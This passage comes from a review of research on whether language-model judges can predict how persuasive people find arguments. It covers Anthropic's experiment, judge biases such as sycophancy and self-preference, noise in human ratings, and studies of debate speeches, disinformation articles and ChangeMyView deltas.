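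*Style over Substance*, a study by Samanta, Shohan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, found a similar preference when it tested judges on social conversations among several speakers. The judges preferred lines that sounded like an AI assistant to lines that sounded like natural talk.

Even so, self-preference can't explain much of Anthropic's result if the automatic version scored a similar mix of arguments to the human one. Claude models wrote about 87% of the arguments in the human study. A judge that added half a point to each of these 1,120 arguments would overrate Claude relative to the human writers, but it would still rank the Claude arguments in the same order. To distort that order, the judge would have to favour some Claude arguments over others for reasons that don't matter to readers, such as a preference for a particular style.

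### Sycophantic agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with any claim made by the user or in the text it is given. A sycophantic model standing in for a human reader would report a large shift in opinion after any argument, good or bad. This differs from prior-belief bias, where the judge favours a text because the judge already agreed with its conclusion.

The later analyses of Anthropic's data fit this explanation well. GPT-4o answered "persuaded" in nearly every case, as one would expect from a model biased toward predicting that arguments work. Labruna and colleagues found the same bias in o3 and Google's Gemma 3 12B, which both predicted that ratings would rise however persuasive the argument was. They then added a sentence to the prompt pointing out that ratings can fall as well as rise. They report that this fixed the bias, but the predictions improved only slightly.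 Gemma's typical error fell from 2.09 points to 1.89, and o3's from 1.00 to 0.99. Removing the bias evidently did little to help the models predict which readers would change their ratings.

Pohl and colleagues found a milder form of overreaction. Their models' stated views changed more often than people's did, but the changes tended to be smaller. Five of the six models had no significant overall lean in one direction, although errors on different topics partly cancelled out in that average.

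Over-agreement alone doesn't produce a low correlation either. Suppose three arguments shift people by 0, 1 and 2 points, and a sycophantic judge predicts 2, 3 and 4. Every prediction is too high, but the correlation is perfect. Sycophancy lowers the correlation when it pushes nearly every score to the same value, as with GPT-4o, because little variation is left to compare with the human scores.

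### Social reasoning

Anthropic also suggests that models lacked the "pragmatic reasoning" needed to judge something as social as persuasion. Pragmatic reasoning means working out what a remark does in its context, such as whether it answers an objection or changes the subject.

Samanta and colleagues tested language model judges, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, and found that their agreement with people was close to chance (Cohen's kappa of about 0.11 to 0.17). The weakness therefore persisted in models released after 2024. The judges could tell when a conversation had drifted far off topic, but otherwise they responded mainly to style. Because they were evaluating dialogue rather than predicting attitude change, the results support Anthropic's suggestion only by analogy.

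The debate transcripts are a better test because some of the questions about them had fairly clear answers. De Wynter and Yuan asked whether a speaker gave reasons for a claim, whether the reasons were relevant and whether the speaker dealt with counterarguments. On these and similar questions, the annotators agreed closely with each other, with an average weighted kappa of 0.86 (weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement). The best model judge averaged about 0.3 with the annotators. The models tended to overuse a single label, and often marked a claim as having no reasons when the annotators saw some. They were also less consistent with themselves than people were, naming the player to whose arguments they had given the most points as the winner 55% of the time, compared with 73% for people.

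The human labels are unlikely to explain these failures, since people agreed so well. de Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models don't understand the debates. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 51 transcripts and judges such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. Two of the judges, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1, often failed to follow the answer format. GPT-4o also scored 85.5% on pairs of short arguments, which shows that it had some sense of what people find convincing.

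The annotators' agreement on who won had a kappa of only 0.41, so a low score on that question is weaker evidence against a judge.

### Noise in the human scores

A fourth possible explanation, which Anthropic doesn't list, is that the human scores were too noisy for any judge to match. Three people read each argument. If one was tired, one already agreed and one disliked the topic, their average score would be a poor measure of how persuasive the argument was.

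The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between the arguments. The rest comes from who happened to read them and from chance. Averaging over more readers raises reliability, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the amount. If r is the reliability of one reader's score and k is the number of readers, the reliability of their mean is:

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

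If one reader's shift has a reliability of 0.1, the mean shift of three readers has a reliability of 0.3 / 1.2, or 0.25. The 0.1 is an assumed value, not a figure from Anthropic.

Low reliability limits how high a correlation can go, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of judge × reliability of human scores)

A perfect judge has a true correlation of 1 and a reliability of 1. Against human scores with a reliability of 0.25, its expected correlation is √0.25, or 0.5. A good but imperfect judge, with a true correlation of 0.6, would reach about 0.3, and a researcher who saw 0.3 might reasonably write that the scores did not correlate well. Testing more arguments wouldn't help, because it would only measure the 0.3 more precisely. The limit rises only with more readers per argument:

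| Readers per argument | Reliability of their mean | Expected correlation for a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 39 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

An assumed reliability of 0.1 is in line with what researchers find when people rate arguments. In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), ten annotators per argument said whether they would recommend it to a friend for a speech, and the average annotator's reliability score was 0.12. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.188 for judgements of which debater was more persuasive. For persuasive images, *PVP* (2025) found agreement at about chance level. These agreement statistics aren't the same as the r in the formula, but if r were 0.188, the limit with three readers would still be only about 0.64.

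All three figures concern perceived persuasiveness. A shift in attitude may be even noisier, because it is the difference between two ratings and contains the random error of both.

Noise also affects how to interpret the near-zero correlations that Pohl and colleagues found. Some participants found a comment the most convincing of the three, while others found the same comment the least convincing. The models ranked the comments in much the same way whichever participant they were simulating. Because participants disagreed so much, even a model that correctly predicted the average reader's ranking would have scored poorly against individuals.

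Noise doesn't explain why GPT-4o called almost everyone persuaded, or why judges made mistakes about debates on questions where the annotators agreed. It also matters much less for averages over many arguments. In the study with an alpha of 0.188, the overall ranking of 22 debaters was still stable. Each Claude model's average in Anthropic's experiment came from roughly 670 readers, so the rise in persuasiveness from one generation to the next can be real even if the score of any single argument is almost useless. Noise could be a large part of why the automatic version failed if Anthropic compared the scores argument by argument, but it is a poor explanation if Anthropic compared the automatic scores with those averages.

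Researchers can check for this by estimating the reliability of each set of scores and dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Dementaviciute and colleagues did this when comparing automated persuasion tests and concluded that noise was unlikely to explain why the tests disagreed. The same check on Anthropic's experiment could use the released data, which include each reader's two ratings, but it would also need a judge's scores for the same arguments, which Anthropic's post does not provide.

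## Judges compared with human ratings of debate speeches and false news articles

Anthropic's experiment had only three readers per argument, which may have been too few to show how well its automatic judge performed. Some later studies gave a similar task to people and models and collected many more ratings per text. In one of them, the strongest model judges ranked debate speeches much as people did, but in another, model judges' rankings of disinformation articles matched readers' rankings only weakly. Both studies compared model and human ratings of perceived persuasiveness and similar impressions of a text, and neither measured attitude change.

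### Debate speeches

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 631 opening speeches, each arguing for a motion such as "We should ban anonymous posts". IBM had gathered the speeches while building Project Debater, a program that debated against people. Of these, 152 were transcripts of speeches by expert debaters, and the other 479 came from automatic methods of very uneven quality. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, wrote some of the automatic speeches, other programs strung together arguments written by crowdworkers, and Project Debater produced its own.

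Fifteen people, from a pool of 443, rated each speech. They rated their agreement with the statement "This speech is a good opening speech for supporting the topic" on a scale from 1 to 5. IBM also included deliberately weak speeches to catch careless raters. Sternlicht and colleagues gave the models instructions that closely matched those given to the human raters, asking the models to imagine sitting in the audience of a debate.

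Sternlicht and colleagues first compared the models with individual people. They took pairs of annotators who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches and calculated each pair's weighted kappa. Then they replaced one person in each pair with a model and recalculated it. Several models agreed with the remaining person about as well as the replaced person had, and Qwen-2.5-72B agreed more closely.

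The second comparison was with the average of all 15 ratings, using a version of Kendall's tau. Larger models generally did better, and the stronger judges had a tau above 0.5. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.5 means that the judge and the crowd agree on the better speech in about three out of four pairs. OpenAI's o3 was an exception to the trend with size, doing worse than its general ability would suggest. Asking for a sentence or two of justification before the score helped most of the larger models slightly and made some of the small ones worse.

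Kappa and tau sometimes ranked the judges differently. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B but a lower tau. Kappa is higher when a judge uses the 1-to-5 scale the way people do, while tau depends only on the order of the scores. A developer who wants to pick the best of several speeches needs a judge with a good tau, but predicting whether an audience would give a speech at least 4 requires scores that match people's.

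Sternlicht and colleagues also averaged the scores for each source of speeches. For five of the strongest judges, these averages correlated with people's at between 0.85 and 0.92. However, there were only eight sources, ranging from GPT-2 to expert debaters, so a judge can get a high correlation just by telling the good sources from the bad ones. Even with these high correlations, the judges did not reproduce people's exact ranking of the sources.

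### Harsher scores, and a preference nobody checked

The stronger judges gave lower scores than people did, especially to synthetic speeches. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the expert debaters an average of about 4, as people did, but it gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. The gap between GPT-2 and the experts was therefore about 2.5 points in Qwen's ratings, compared with a little over half a point in people's. The discrepancy was smaller for speeches assembled from human arguments. A developer who used such a judge to compare two systems would often learn which one people prefer, but could badly overestimate how strongly they prefer it.

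Sternlicht and colleagues offer two explanations. Strong judges may be more decisive, and averaging over 15 people smooths out any one person's extreme ratings. Other strong judges scored similarly, which weakens the second explanation. It would fit better if only one model were strict, since a single strict person would also differ from the group's average.

It's also possible that the judges were right about GPT-2 and the crowd was too generous. Looking up the answer can settle a disagreement about a fact, but not this one. If the aim is to predict how an audience responds, the audience's scores are the correct answer even when they are generous.

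The human ratings also predate modern language models, so Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, two per topic. All five strong judges scored these speeches above those of the expert debaters. Nobody collected human ratings of the new speeches, so we can't check whether people share this preference.

The judges' scores need checking against human ratings, partly because one of the five judges, GPT-4.1-mini, comes from the same family as the speechwriter, GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B do not, but a judge may also favour text that resembles its own, as de Wynter and Yuan's debate transcripts suggested. The speeches also differed in format. GPT-4.1 wrote tidy paragraphs with an opening, three arguments and a summary, while the experts' speeches were transcripts of people talking. Sternlicht and colleagues summarised the reasons Llama-3.3-70B gave for its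 scores, and in that summary GPT-4.1's speeches were the clearest and most coherent. They accept that a bias towards style may have raised the scores.

The earlier results also may not carry over to this comparison. They showed that the judges could separate weak speeches from good ones, but deciding whether GPT-4.1 beats an expert means comparing two good speeches, one of them in a style that did not exist when people rated the originals. GPT-4.1 may well write better opening speeches than the experts did, but scores from five judges that all favor tidy structure are weak evidence of this, and even weaker evidence that the speeches would change an audience's mind.

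### Disinformation articles

Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Judgments*, similarly compared human and model ratings of 290 disinformation articles generated by language models. They used 2,043 ratings from human readers, about seven per article, and scores from eight leading models. They were concerned because researchers increasingly use LLM judges in place of human readers, while the danger of a false article depends on how readers respond to it.

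The judges were typically harsher than the readers, as they were with the debate speeches. But this time their ranking of the articles also matched the readers' ranking only weakly. Xu and colleagues examined which features of an article went with high and low scores, and found that the judges put more weight on logical rigour than readers did and penalised emotional intensity more strongly.

Suppose one false article about a vaccine cites an invented trial and reasons carefully from its results, and another describes a mother watching her child have a seizure. A judge that prefers evidence and careful reasoning to emotional stories would score the first far above the second. Readers might rate them about equally, or find the second more persuasive. A safety team that relied on the judge would then underestimate how persuasive the second article is, and it could be the one that spreads.

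The judges' preference for logic may be in the right direction, since logical arguments and evidence moved readers more than emotional rhetoric did in Anthropic's experiment. But judges can still go wrong by giving logic more weight than readers do.

### Why a unanimous panel can be wrong

Xu and colleagues' most useful finding is that the eight models agreed far more with one another than with the readers. Adding judges is a common way to make an automatic evaluation look more reliable, but even if eight models from several developers all give an article a low score, readers may rate it differently.

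The trouble is that adding judges only removes the errors they don't share. Suppose a judge's score for an article has three unrelated parts:

judge's score = average reader's response + shared bias + individual error

The shared bias varies from article to article but is the same for every judge, such as a penalty that grows with emotional language. (Equal harshness towards every article would lower the scores but leave the order alone.) The individual error differs from judge to judge. If V stands for the variance of each part and k for the number of judges, the correlation between the panel's average score and the readers' response is:

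r = √(V_readers / (V_readers + V_bias + V_error / k))

Adding judges reduces only the individual error. In an invented example, the readers' response has a variance of 1, the shared bias 3 and the individual error 1. A single judge's correlation with readers is then only 0.45, even though any two judges have a correlation of 0.80. A panel of eight reaches 0.49 with readers, and no panel, however large, can exceed 0.50.

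Even unbiased judges would agree with each other more than with human ratings, because human ratings are noisy. With the reliability assumed earlier for Anthropic's readers, a perfect judge's expected correlation with the average of seven readers would be only about 0.66, while two perfect judges would agree completely. So the gap alone doesn't prove that the judges share a bias. The judges' harsher scores are better evidence, since random error would raise readers' ratings about as often as it lowered them.

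In a small test on debate speeches, Sternlicht and colleagues combined three weaker judges into a panel and gained five points of agreement with people. When they combined the judges with a tau above 0.5, the panel did no better. These results are consistent with weak judges making many separate mistakes that cancel out, while strong judges mostly make the same ones.

Judges can also share a tendency to be too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judges with clinicians on whether a medical AI had shown appropriate uncertainty in 50 items. All four judges were more permissive than the stricter of two independent clinicians. GPT-5.5 made 16 lenient errors and one strict one, while Grok, the most balanced of the four, made ten lenient errors and four strict ones. The paper concludes that "more judges was not more valid". However, the clinicians agreed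 with each other only moderately (kappa 0.47), and only GPT-5.5 was clearly too permissive compared with the more lenient clinician.

Tiwari's two small judges were also lenient, scoring answers from a version of GPT-2 higher than people did. The strong judges in the debate study scored GPT-2's speeches lower than people did. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that LLM judges are not consistently harsh, so a developer could not correct for harshness by adjusting every score by the same amount.

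A panel of judges can still help identify texts for human review. When judges disagree about a text, at least one of them must be wrong, so disagreement is more informative than agreement.

### A weak result on trust

Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, used GPT-4o-mini to select plausible misinformation for testing other models. The judge estimated how credible each model-generated passage would feel to an average reader, from 0 to 1, and whether people would share it. Passages that scored at least 0.60 for credibility and received a "yes" on sharing went into the collection.

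To check the filter, two people rated 180 passages from 1 to 5 on how trustworthy each would feel to an average reader, without seeing the judge's decisions. The rank correlation between the judge's credibility score and the average human rating was 0.222. Passages the judge had accepted averaged 3.24 in the human ratings, and those it had rejected averaged 2.95.

The two raters were not very consistent with each other either. Their rank correlation was 0.438, and one gave an average of 3.53 while the other gave 2.75. This noise explains only a small part of GPT-4o-mini's low correlation of 0.222. A perfect judge would still have an expected correlation of about 0.78 with ratings this noisy, and correcting for the noise raises GPT-4o-mini's correlation only to about 0.28.

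In a second test, two people read pairs of passages on the same topic and picked the one that would seem more trustworthy. They agreed on 87% of 200 pairs, with a kappa of 0.79, compared with a kappa of 0.35 for ratings of single passages. In 46 of the pairs, both raters chose the same passage and the judge had accepted one passage and rejected the other. Even though the raters agreed with each other on these pairs, their choice matched the judge's in only 29 of them (63%), which is not significantly better than chance.

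Kanaan and colleagues present the results of both tests as a limitation of the judge. They use the judge only to assemble texts, never to measure how deceptive a text is.

### A favourable result on one topic

Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, report a better result. They built a system that steers how a language model plans an argument, and used LLM judges to compare the arguments it produced. To check the judges' scores against human judgments, they recruited 288 participants online. Each participant saw ten pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics and chose one argument from each pair. About 58 people judged each of the 50 pairs.

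GPT-5-mini chose the same argument as the human majority in 72% of the pairs, while two people agreed with each other 56% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.118. In a statistical test of whether the model could replace human annotators, it was at least as good as a left-out person 84.1% of the time at matching the rest of the group.

The 72% and the 56% are not directly comparable, since a majority is easier to match than one person. If every pair split people in the same proportion, and p is the share who chose the more popular argument, two random people would agree with this probability:

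p² + (1 − p)² = 0.56

This gives a p of about 0.67, so a typical participant would match the majority about 67% of the time. If the split varied from pair to pair, the figure would be lower. The judge was therefore a little better than a typical participant at guessing what most participants preferred.

The 72% figure is also uncertain. It represents 36 correct choices out of 50 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 83%. Bamberger and colleagues used three judges and five topics in their wider analysis, but the human check covered only one judge and one topic, and they limit their conclusion to those.

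### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many ways that no single one can take the credit or the blame.

| Study | Texts | People per text or pair | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sternlicht and colleagues | Debate speeches, from GPT-2's to expert debaters' | 15 | Rated the speech as an opening |
| Xu and colleagues | Disinformation articles by language models | About 7 | Rated the article |
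| Kanaan and colleagues | News-like passages by language models | 2 | Rated how trustworthy it would feel to an average reader |
| Bamberger and colleagues | One system's arguments for one policy | About 58 | Chose between two arguments |

The range of quality in the sample probably explains a good deal. As on MT-Bench, judges match people more easily when the texts are far apart in quality. If a judge has a correlation of r with people on a varied sample, and makes errors of the same size on a narrower one, its correlation there will be:

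r_narrow = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here u is the spread of human scores in the narrow sample divided by the spread in the varied one. A judge with a correlation of 0.8 on a varied set would fall to about 0.47 on a set with 40% of the spread, without getting any worse at judging. Kanaan and colleagues' sample was narrow because two thirds of the passages had already passed the judge's filter, and most of the passages it rejected failed on sharing rather than credibility. Calculating each judge's correlation on the 152 expert debate speeches alone could test this directly.

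Range doesn't explain everything, however. Bamberger and colleagues' arguments all came from one system and took the same side of one question, yet GPT-5-mini did better than chance. Also, a narrow range lowers a correlation without making a judge harsher.

Another possible explanation is that judges penalise articles for being false. Developers train models to avoid spreading misinformation, so a model that identifies an article as false may mark it down even when the task is to estimate how readers would respond to it. This would resemble prior-belief bias. It would also fit Xu and colleagues' results well, because all their articles were disinformation and the judges scored them harshly.

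The other studies suggest that disapproval of falsehood can't be the whole explanation. Strong judges also rated debate speeches harshly, though these were not written to deceive. Kanaan and colleagues' judge did poorly on material that was mostly true. The generators had been instructed to write misinformation, but an audit of 150 accepted passages found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, eight misleading and none verifiably false.

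Kanaan and colleagues also found hints that a judge may react more to a text's appearance than to its truth. For a later experiment, they generated 980 false notices asking readers to do something. GPT-4o-mini accepted 77% to 88% of those about schedules and other logistics, but none of 400 about consumer finance and one of 400 about disaster relief. These rates reflect more than credibility, because a notice also had to seem likely to spread, and few people would pass on a demand for payment. A better test would show judges and readers a true and a false version of the same article, written in the same style. If only the judges' scores fell for the false version, disapproval would be the likely cause.

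The question raters are asked also matters. IBM's raters judged whether a speech was a good opening, which is partly a question of craft that a model can answer by looking for structure and relevant arguments. Kanaan and colleagues' raters had to guess how a claim would feel to someone else. Bamberger and colleagues' participants only had to say which of two arguments they preferred, and a forced choice doesn't require people and models to agree on what a rating of 3 means.

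None of the four studies asked people for their own view of the issue before and after reading. A forced choice is an especially poor measure of attitude change because it produces a winner even if neither argument changed anyone's mind. GPT-5-mini would have scored the same 72% whether the winning arguments had persuaded a third of the participants to support a plastics ban or none of them.

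## Judges compared with Reddit users who said their minds had changed

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite strangers to argue against it, and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. These marks record whether a text changed someone's view, which the ratings of speeches and news articles did not. Language models predict the marks only slightly better than chance, although crowdworkers who tried a similar task did little better.

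### Posts, replies and deltas

Posters have to explain their view in at least 500 characters and respond promptly to challengers. If a reply changes a poster's view, the poster answers it with a delta (Δ) and explains what changed and why. For *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected about 20,600 threads from January 2013 to August 2015, and many later studies use their collection.

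One author in the collection argued that drivers should choose their own speed as long as they weren't reckless. One reply asked who would define reckless driving and how courts would assign blame after a crash. Another reply described a highway where some drivers do 40 miles an hour and others 65, and argued that speed limits let drivers know what to expect from one another. Both objections are sensible, but only the second earned a delta.

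A delta is better evidence of attitude change than a persuasiveness rating because it comes from the person who held the view. But it is still a public statement, not a measurement of that person's attitude before and after reading the reply. Posters also award the same delta whether they abandon their whole position or accept a substantial exception. Replies are not randomly assigned to posters, so deltas depend on more than the text. In threads with at least ten challengers, Tan and colleagues found that the first two were about three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth.

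### Eight models and 6,032 replies

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used this collection to test eight models. They took 2,262 posts on which at least one direct reply had earned a delta without further discussion. They paired each successful reply with a random unsuccessful reply to the same post, which gave 3,016 pairs. The models judged the replies one at a time. In the main version, the researchers told the model that it was the post's author, showed it the post and one reply, and asked whether the reply had changed its view. They instructed it to award a delta if the original claim "no longer fully represents what you believe".

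Cohen's kappa with the real authors ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because exactly half the replies had succeeded, a judge that guesses is right half the time, however often it says yes. GPT-5.5 was wrong about 41.1% of the replies and right about 58.9%, so:

κ = (0.589 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.178

Out of every 100 replies, GPT-5.5 judged about nine more correctly than a coin toss would, and GPT-4o-mini about four more. Seven of the eight models gave mostly the same verdicts when Chen and colleagues repeated the test, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the errors. The models also agreed with one another more than with the Reddit users. Similarly, the models that judged disinformation articles agreed with one another more than with readers.

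Models with similar error rates made opposite mistakes. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4.7 rejected too many replies, while GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted too many. MiniMax-M2.5 made both errors about equally often. The published error rates for the two most extreme models imply these acceptance rates:

| Model | Successful replies accepted | Unsuccessful replies accepted | Kappa |
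|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 27% | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 75% | 0.09 |

When half the replies are successful, kappa equals the rate at which a judge accepts successful replies minus the rate at which it accepts unsuccessful ones. Gemini recognised most of the successful replies, but only because it accepted most replies of both kinds.

Accepting most replies would be a bigger problem where few succeed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies earn a delta. At the rates in the table, Gemini would accept 42 of those 50 and about 714 of the other 950. Only 5.6% of the replies it accepted would have earned a delta, compared with 5% of all replies.

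### What authors and models respond to

Chen and colleagues also compared the features of replies that persuaded posters with those of replies that models accepted. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both. The clearest difference was in novelty, measured by how little vocabulary a reply shared with the post. Posters were more likely to award a delta to novel replies (an odds ratio of 1.15, where 1 means no association), but models were less likely to accept them (0.91). This may be because models treat shared vocabulary as a sign of relevance, while posters who have already thought about the topic need to hear something new. Tan and colleagues had already found that successful replies introduced different content words, but they studied the same threads, so the two findings aren't independent.

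Confident words such as "certainly" were associated with success among authors (odds ratio 1.07) but made no clear difference to models (1.01). Both effects are small, and the analysis doesn't test whether they differ. The conclusion that models respond more to bullet points and numbered lists is even weaker, because the odds ratios were nearly identical (1.06 for authors and 1.05 for models). Only the models' figure was statistically significant, which is unsurprising because it pools eight verdicts on every reply.

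Reddit users and models differed more on emotional appeals. Users gave deltas to 42% of the replies that relied on emotion alone, while models accepted 24% of them on average. Only about 60 replies, or 1% of the sample, were of this kind, so the 95% confidence interval for the 42% figure runs from about 30% to 54%. Still, the difference is in the same direction as Xu and colleagues' finding that judges penalised emotional intensity more than readers did.

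Models gave more weight than Reddit users did to signals of credibility, such as personal experience or expert sources. When a reply combined these signals with logic and emotion, models accepted it 66% of the time on average, and the original posters gave it a delta, which marks a changed mind, 57% of the time.

The kind of emotional appeal probably matters. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) labelled the strategies in replies on the same forum and tested which ones predicted a delta. Replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to earn one, and replies that attacked the original poster's assumptions were less likely to. Emotional language made no measurable difference. Chen and colleagues' emotional category included appeals to empathy, so the posters in their study may have responded more to feeling understood than to strong emotion.

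### Playing the author or observing

Chen and colleagues repeated the test but prompted each model to predict, as an outside observer, whether the reply would change the author's view. All eight models accepted fewer replies. The largest change was in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which accepted about 80% of the replies as the author and 20% as an observer. Its accuracy fell only from 54% to 53%, but its two sets of verdicts matched on just 41% of the replies. A developer who used it to estimate how many people an argument would persuade could get either 80% or 20%, depending on a few words in the prompt.

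Sycophancy is a likely cause, because a model that plays the author is answering an argument addressed to it. People tend to err in the other direction, believing that persuasive messages affect others more than themselves. The observer prompt introduced a strong bias towards rejection, but it also brought most of the models' cue weights closer to the authors', which could make it more useful for studying what persuades people.

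### Why Ψ-Bench reports a much better result

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, June 2026), a benchmark built partly from ChangeMyView, tests how well models can persuade simulated people. To check their judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, the researchers had it score real ChangeMyView conversations from 1 to 9 for persuasive effect. The scores reached an AUC of 96.0, so the judge appeared to identify successful persuasion almost perfectly. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen successful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Written as a percentage, it is 50 for guessing and 100 for perfect separation.

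The main reason for the gap is that the Ψ-Bench judge could read the response of the post's author. Its instructions were to score the effect by analysing what the author wrote during the conversation. Persuaded authors on the forum explain what changed their minds, so this is mostly a test of reading comprehension. Chen and colleagues' models were given only the post and one reply, and had to predict the author's response.

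Han and colleagues also tested how much the response matters. They replaced the author's last message with one written by a model and asked the judge to score the new version. The AUC fell to 60.5, or to 66.9 if the model that wrote the message had a profile of the author inferred from their Reddit activity and writing style.

These figures can be compared with kappa. For yes-or-no verdicts on a sample in which half the cases are successes:

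AUC = (1 + κ) / 2

GPT-5.5's kappa of 0.178 becomes an AUC of 58.9 on the same scale.

| Test | What the models had to work with | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | The post and one reply | 58.9 |
| Ψ-Bench, last message simulated | The conversation up to the author's last message | 60.5 |
| Ψ-Bench, last message simulated with a profile | The same, plus a profile of the author | 66.9 |
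| Ψ-Bench, real conversation | The whole conversation, including the author's last message | 96.0 |

Most of the apparent conflict disappears when the author's last message is hidden. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different threads and models, and Ψ-Bench's conversations included earlier messages from the author. A nine-point score also records finer distinctions than a yes-or-no verdict, so GPT-5.5 might have done somewhat better if it had given scores.

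The 96.0 score is still useful to researchers who want to cheaply label transcripts of real people responding to arguments. Whether someone said they changed their mind is close to a factual question, and the evidence is in the transcript. The score is no reason to trust the judge's assessment of a text that nobody has read yet.

Ψ-Bench's judge also scored the general quality of the challenger's arguments, and these scores reached an AUC of 76.6. The prompt instructed the judge not to base these scores mainly on whether the author changed their mind, but the judge's input still included the author's response, so this figure may be inflated too.

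### Other predictions without the author's response

Models have also done poorly at picking the successful reply from a pair. Labruna and colleagues had five models, including o3, score the two replies separately. The successful reply got the higher score in only 54% to 57% of pairs. Tan and colleagues, who created the pairs, had found that word count alone identified the successful opening reply about 60% of the time. Showing a model both replies at once didn't help, because it was strongly biased towards whichever came second.

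In *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (Hoang, Ransom and colleagues, 2025), three older open models did slightly better at choosing between two replies. Their accuracy ranged from 57% for Gemma 2 to 65% for Llama 3 70B.

Hoang and colleagues then had the models rate qualities such as how interesting or shareable each reply was, and trained a classifier on the ratings. Its accuracy was between 73% and 83%, which suggests that a model's ratings may contain useful information missing from its verdict. But the classifier was trained on thousands of pairs with known outcomes. The increase from 57% to over 82% with Gemma 2 is also large enough that another team should try to reproduce it.

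Forecasts from unfinished conversations were no better. Freeborn and colleagues cut threads off at a random point and asked two Llama 3.1 models for the probability that the author would eventually award a delta. They measured the errors with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a delta, 0 for none), and compared it with the score of a reference forecast based on the average rate of success:

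Brier skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / reference Brier score)

A skill of 0 means that the model did as well as the reference. The 70-billion-parameter model scored −0.35. Rescaling its forecasts using some known outcomes raised the score to −0.03, but always forecasting the average would still have been slightly more accurate.

### What a missing delta means

A reply without a delta may have failed to persuade the post's author, but the author may instead have never read it, or have changed their mind without saying so. Some replies that Chen and colleagues counted as unsuccessful may have started a discussion that later earned a delta.

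Tan and colleagues tried to limit this problem when they built their pairs. They used only threads with at least ten challengers and at least three failed attempts before the last comment by the thread's author, who had therefore probably seen several of those attempts. They also dropped opening replies of under 50 words, many of which were clarifying questions. Chen and colleagues chose their unsuccessful replies at random, so they may have included good replies that went unread, which would have made the task harder for the models, and throwaway replies, which would have made it easier.

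A simple calculation shows how much the missing deltas could matter. Suppose a share m of the unmarked replies were in fact persuasive, and a perfect judge accepts them along with all the marked ones. Its kappa would be:

κ = 1 − m

If 20% of the unmarked replies were persuasive, a perfect judge would still score 0.80. Missing deltas alone could lower a perfect judge's score to GPT-5.5's 0.178 only if about 82% of the unmarked replies were persuasive, which is hard to believe.

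The Reddit users who wrote the original posts are also an unusual audience. They came to the forum to have their views challenged, and everyone in Chen and colleagues' sample awarded at least one delta. They probably read opposing arguments more carefully than someone who sees the same text in an advertisement. A judge that predicted their responses well might still predict poorly for people who hadn't asked for an argument. The threads are public and more than a decade old, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which should have helped their predictions.

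### How well people predict the same outcomes

Chen and colleagues didn't ask people to make the same predictions, so their results can't show that models are worse than people at making them. A Reddit user knows whether their own mind has changed, but a model has to guess, as any other reader would.

The closest human comparison is in *Persuasive Influence Detection* (Hidey and McKeown, 2018). Hidey and McKeown showed crowdworkers 200 ChangeMyView threads, each with one successful and one unsuccessful challenger, and asked whether each argument would convince the thread's author. The crowdworkers had to spend at least five minutes on a thread and justify their answers. Their majority verdict was right 57.1% of the time, a kappa of about 0.14. That is within the range of Chen and colleagues' eight models, though the threads were different and the crowdworkers saw everything the challenger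 had written, not just the first reply.

Hidey and McKeown also asked people which of the two arguments had succeeded, and report that the majority was right 54.8% of the time. However, their breakdown by topic implies about 69%, so the 54.8% figure is unreliable. If 69% is correct, people were better at choosing between two replies than any of the untrained models that Labruna's and Hoang's teams tested.

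A small neural network that Hidey and McKeown trained on thousands of past threads was right on 63.0% of the single arguments and 72.0% of the pairs. The text therefore contains clues that the crowdworkers missed. The crowdworkers were novices, but campaign professionals also predict persuasion poorly.

The task is hard partly because each delta records one person's response. At the reliability assumed earlier for a single reader in Anthropic's experiment, even a judge that perfectly predicted the average reader's response would have an expected correlation of only 0.32 with individual responses. Kappa is roughly comparable to a correlation on a balanced sample, so GPT-5.5's kappa of 0.178 may be closer to that limit than it looks. The limit could be higher on ChangeMyView, where posters explain why they hold their views.

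People and models also performed similarly on debate.org, a defunct website where users voted on written debates. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) asked models which side had argued more convincingly in 833 political debates, or whether they tied. GPT-4 matched the majority vote in 60.5% of debates, and an individual voter matched it 60.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The votes measure perceived persuasiveness.

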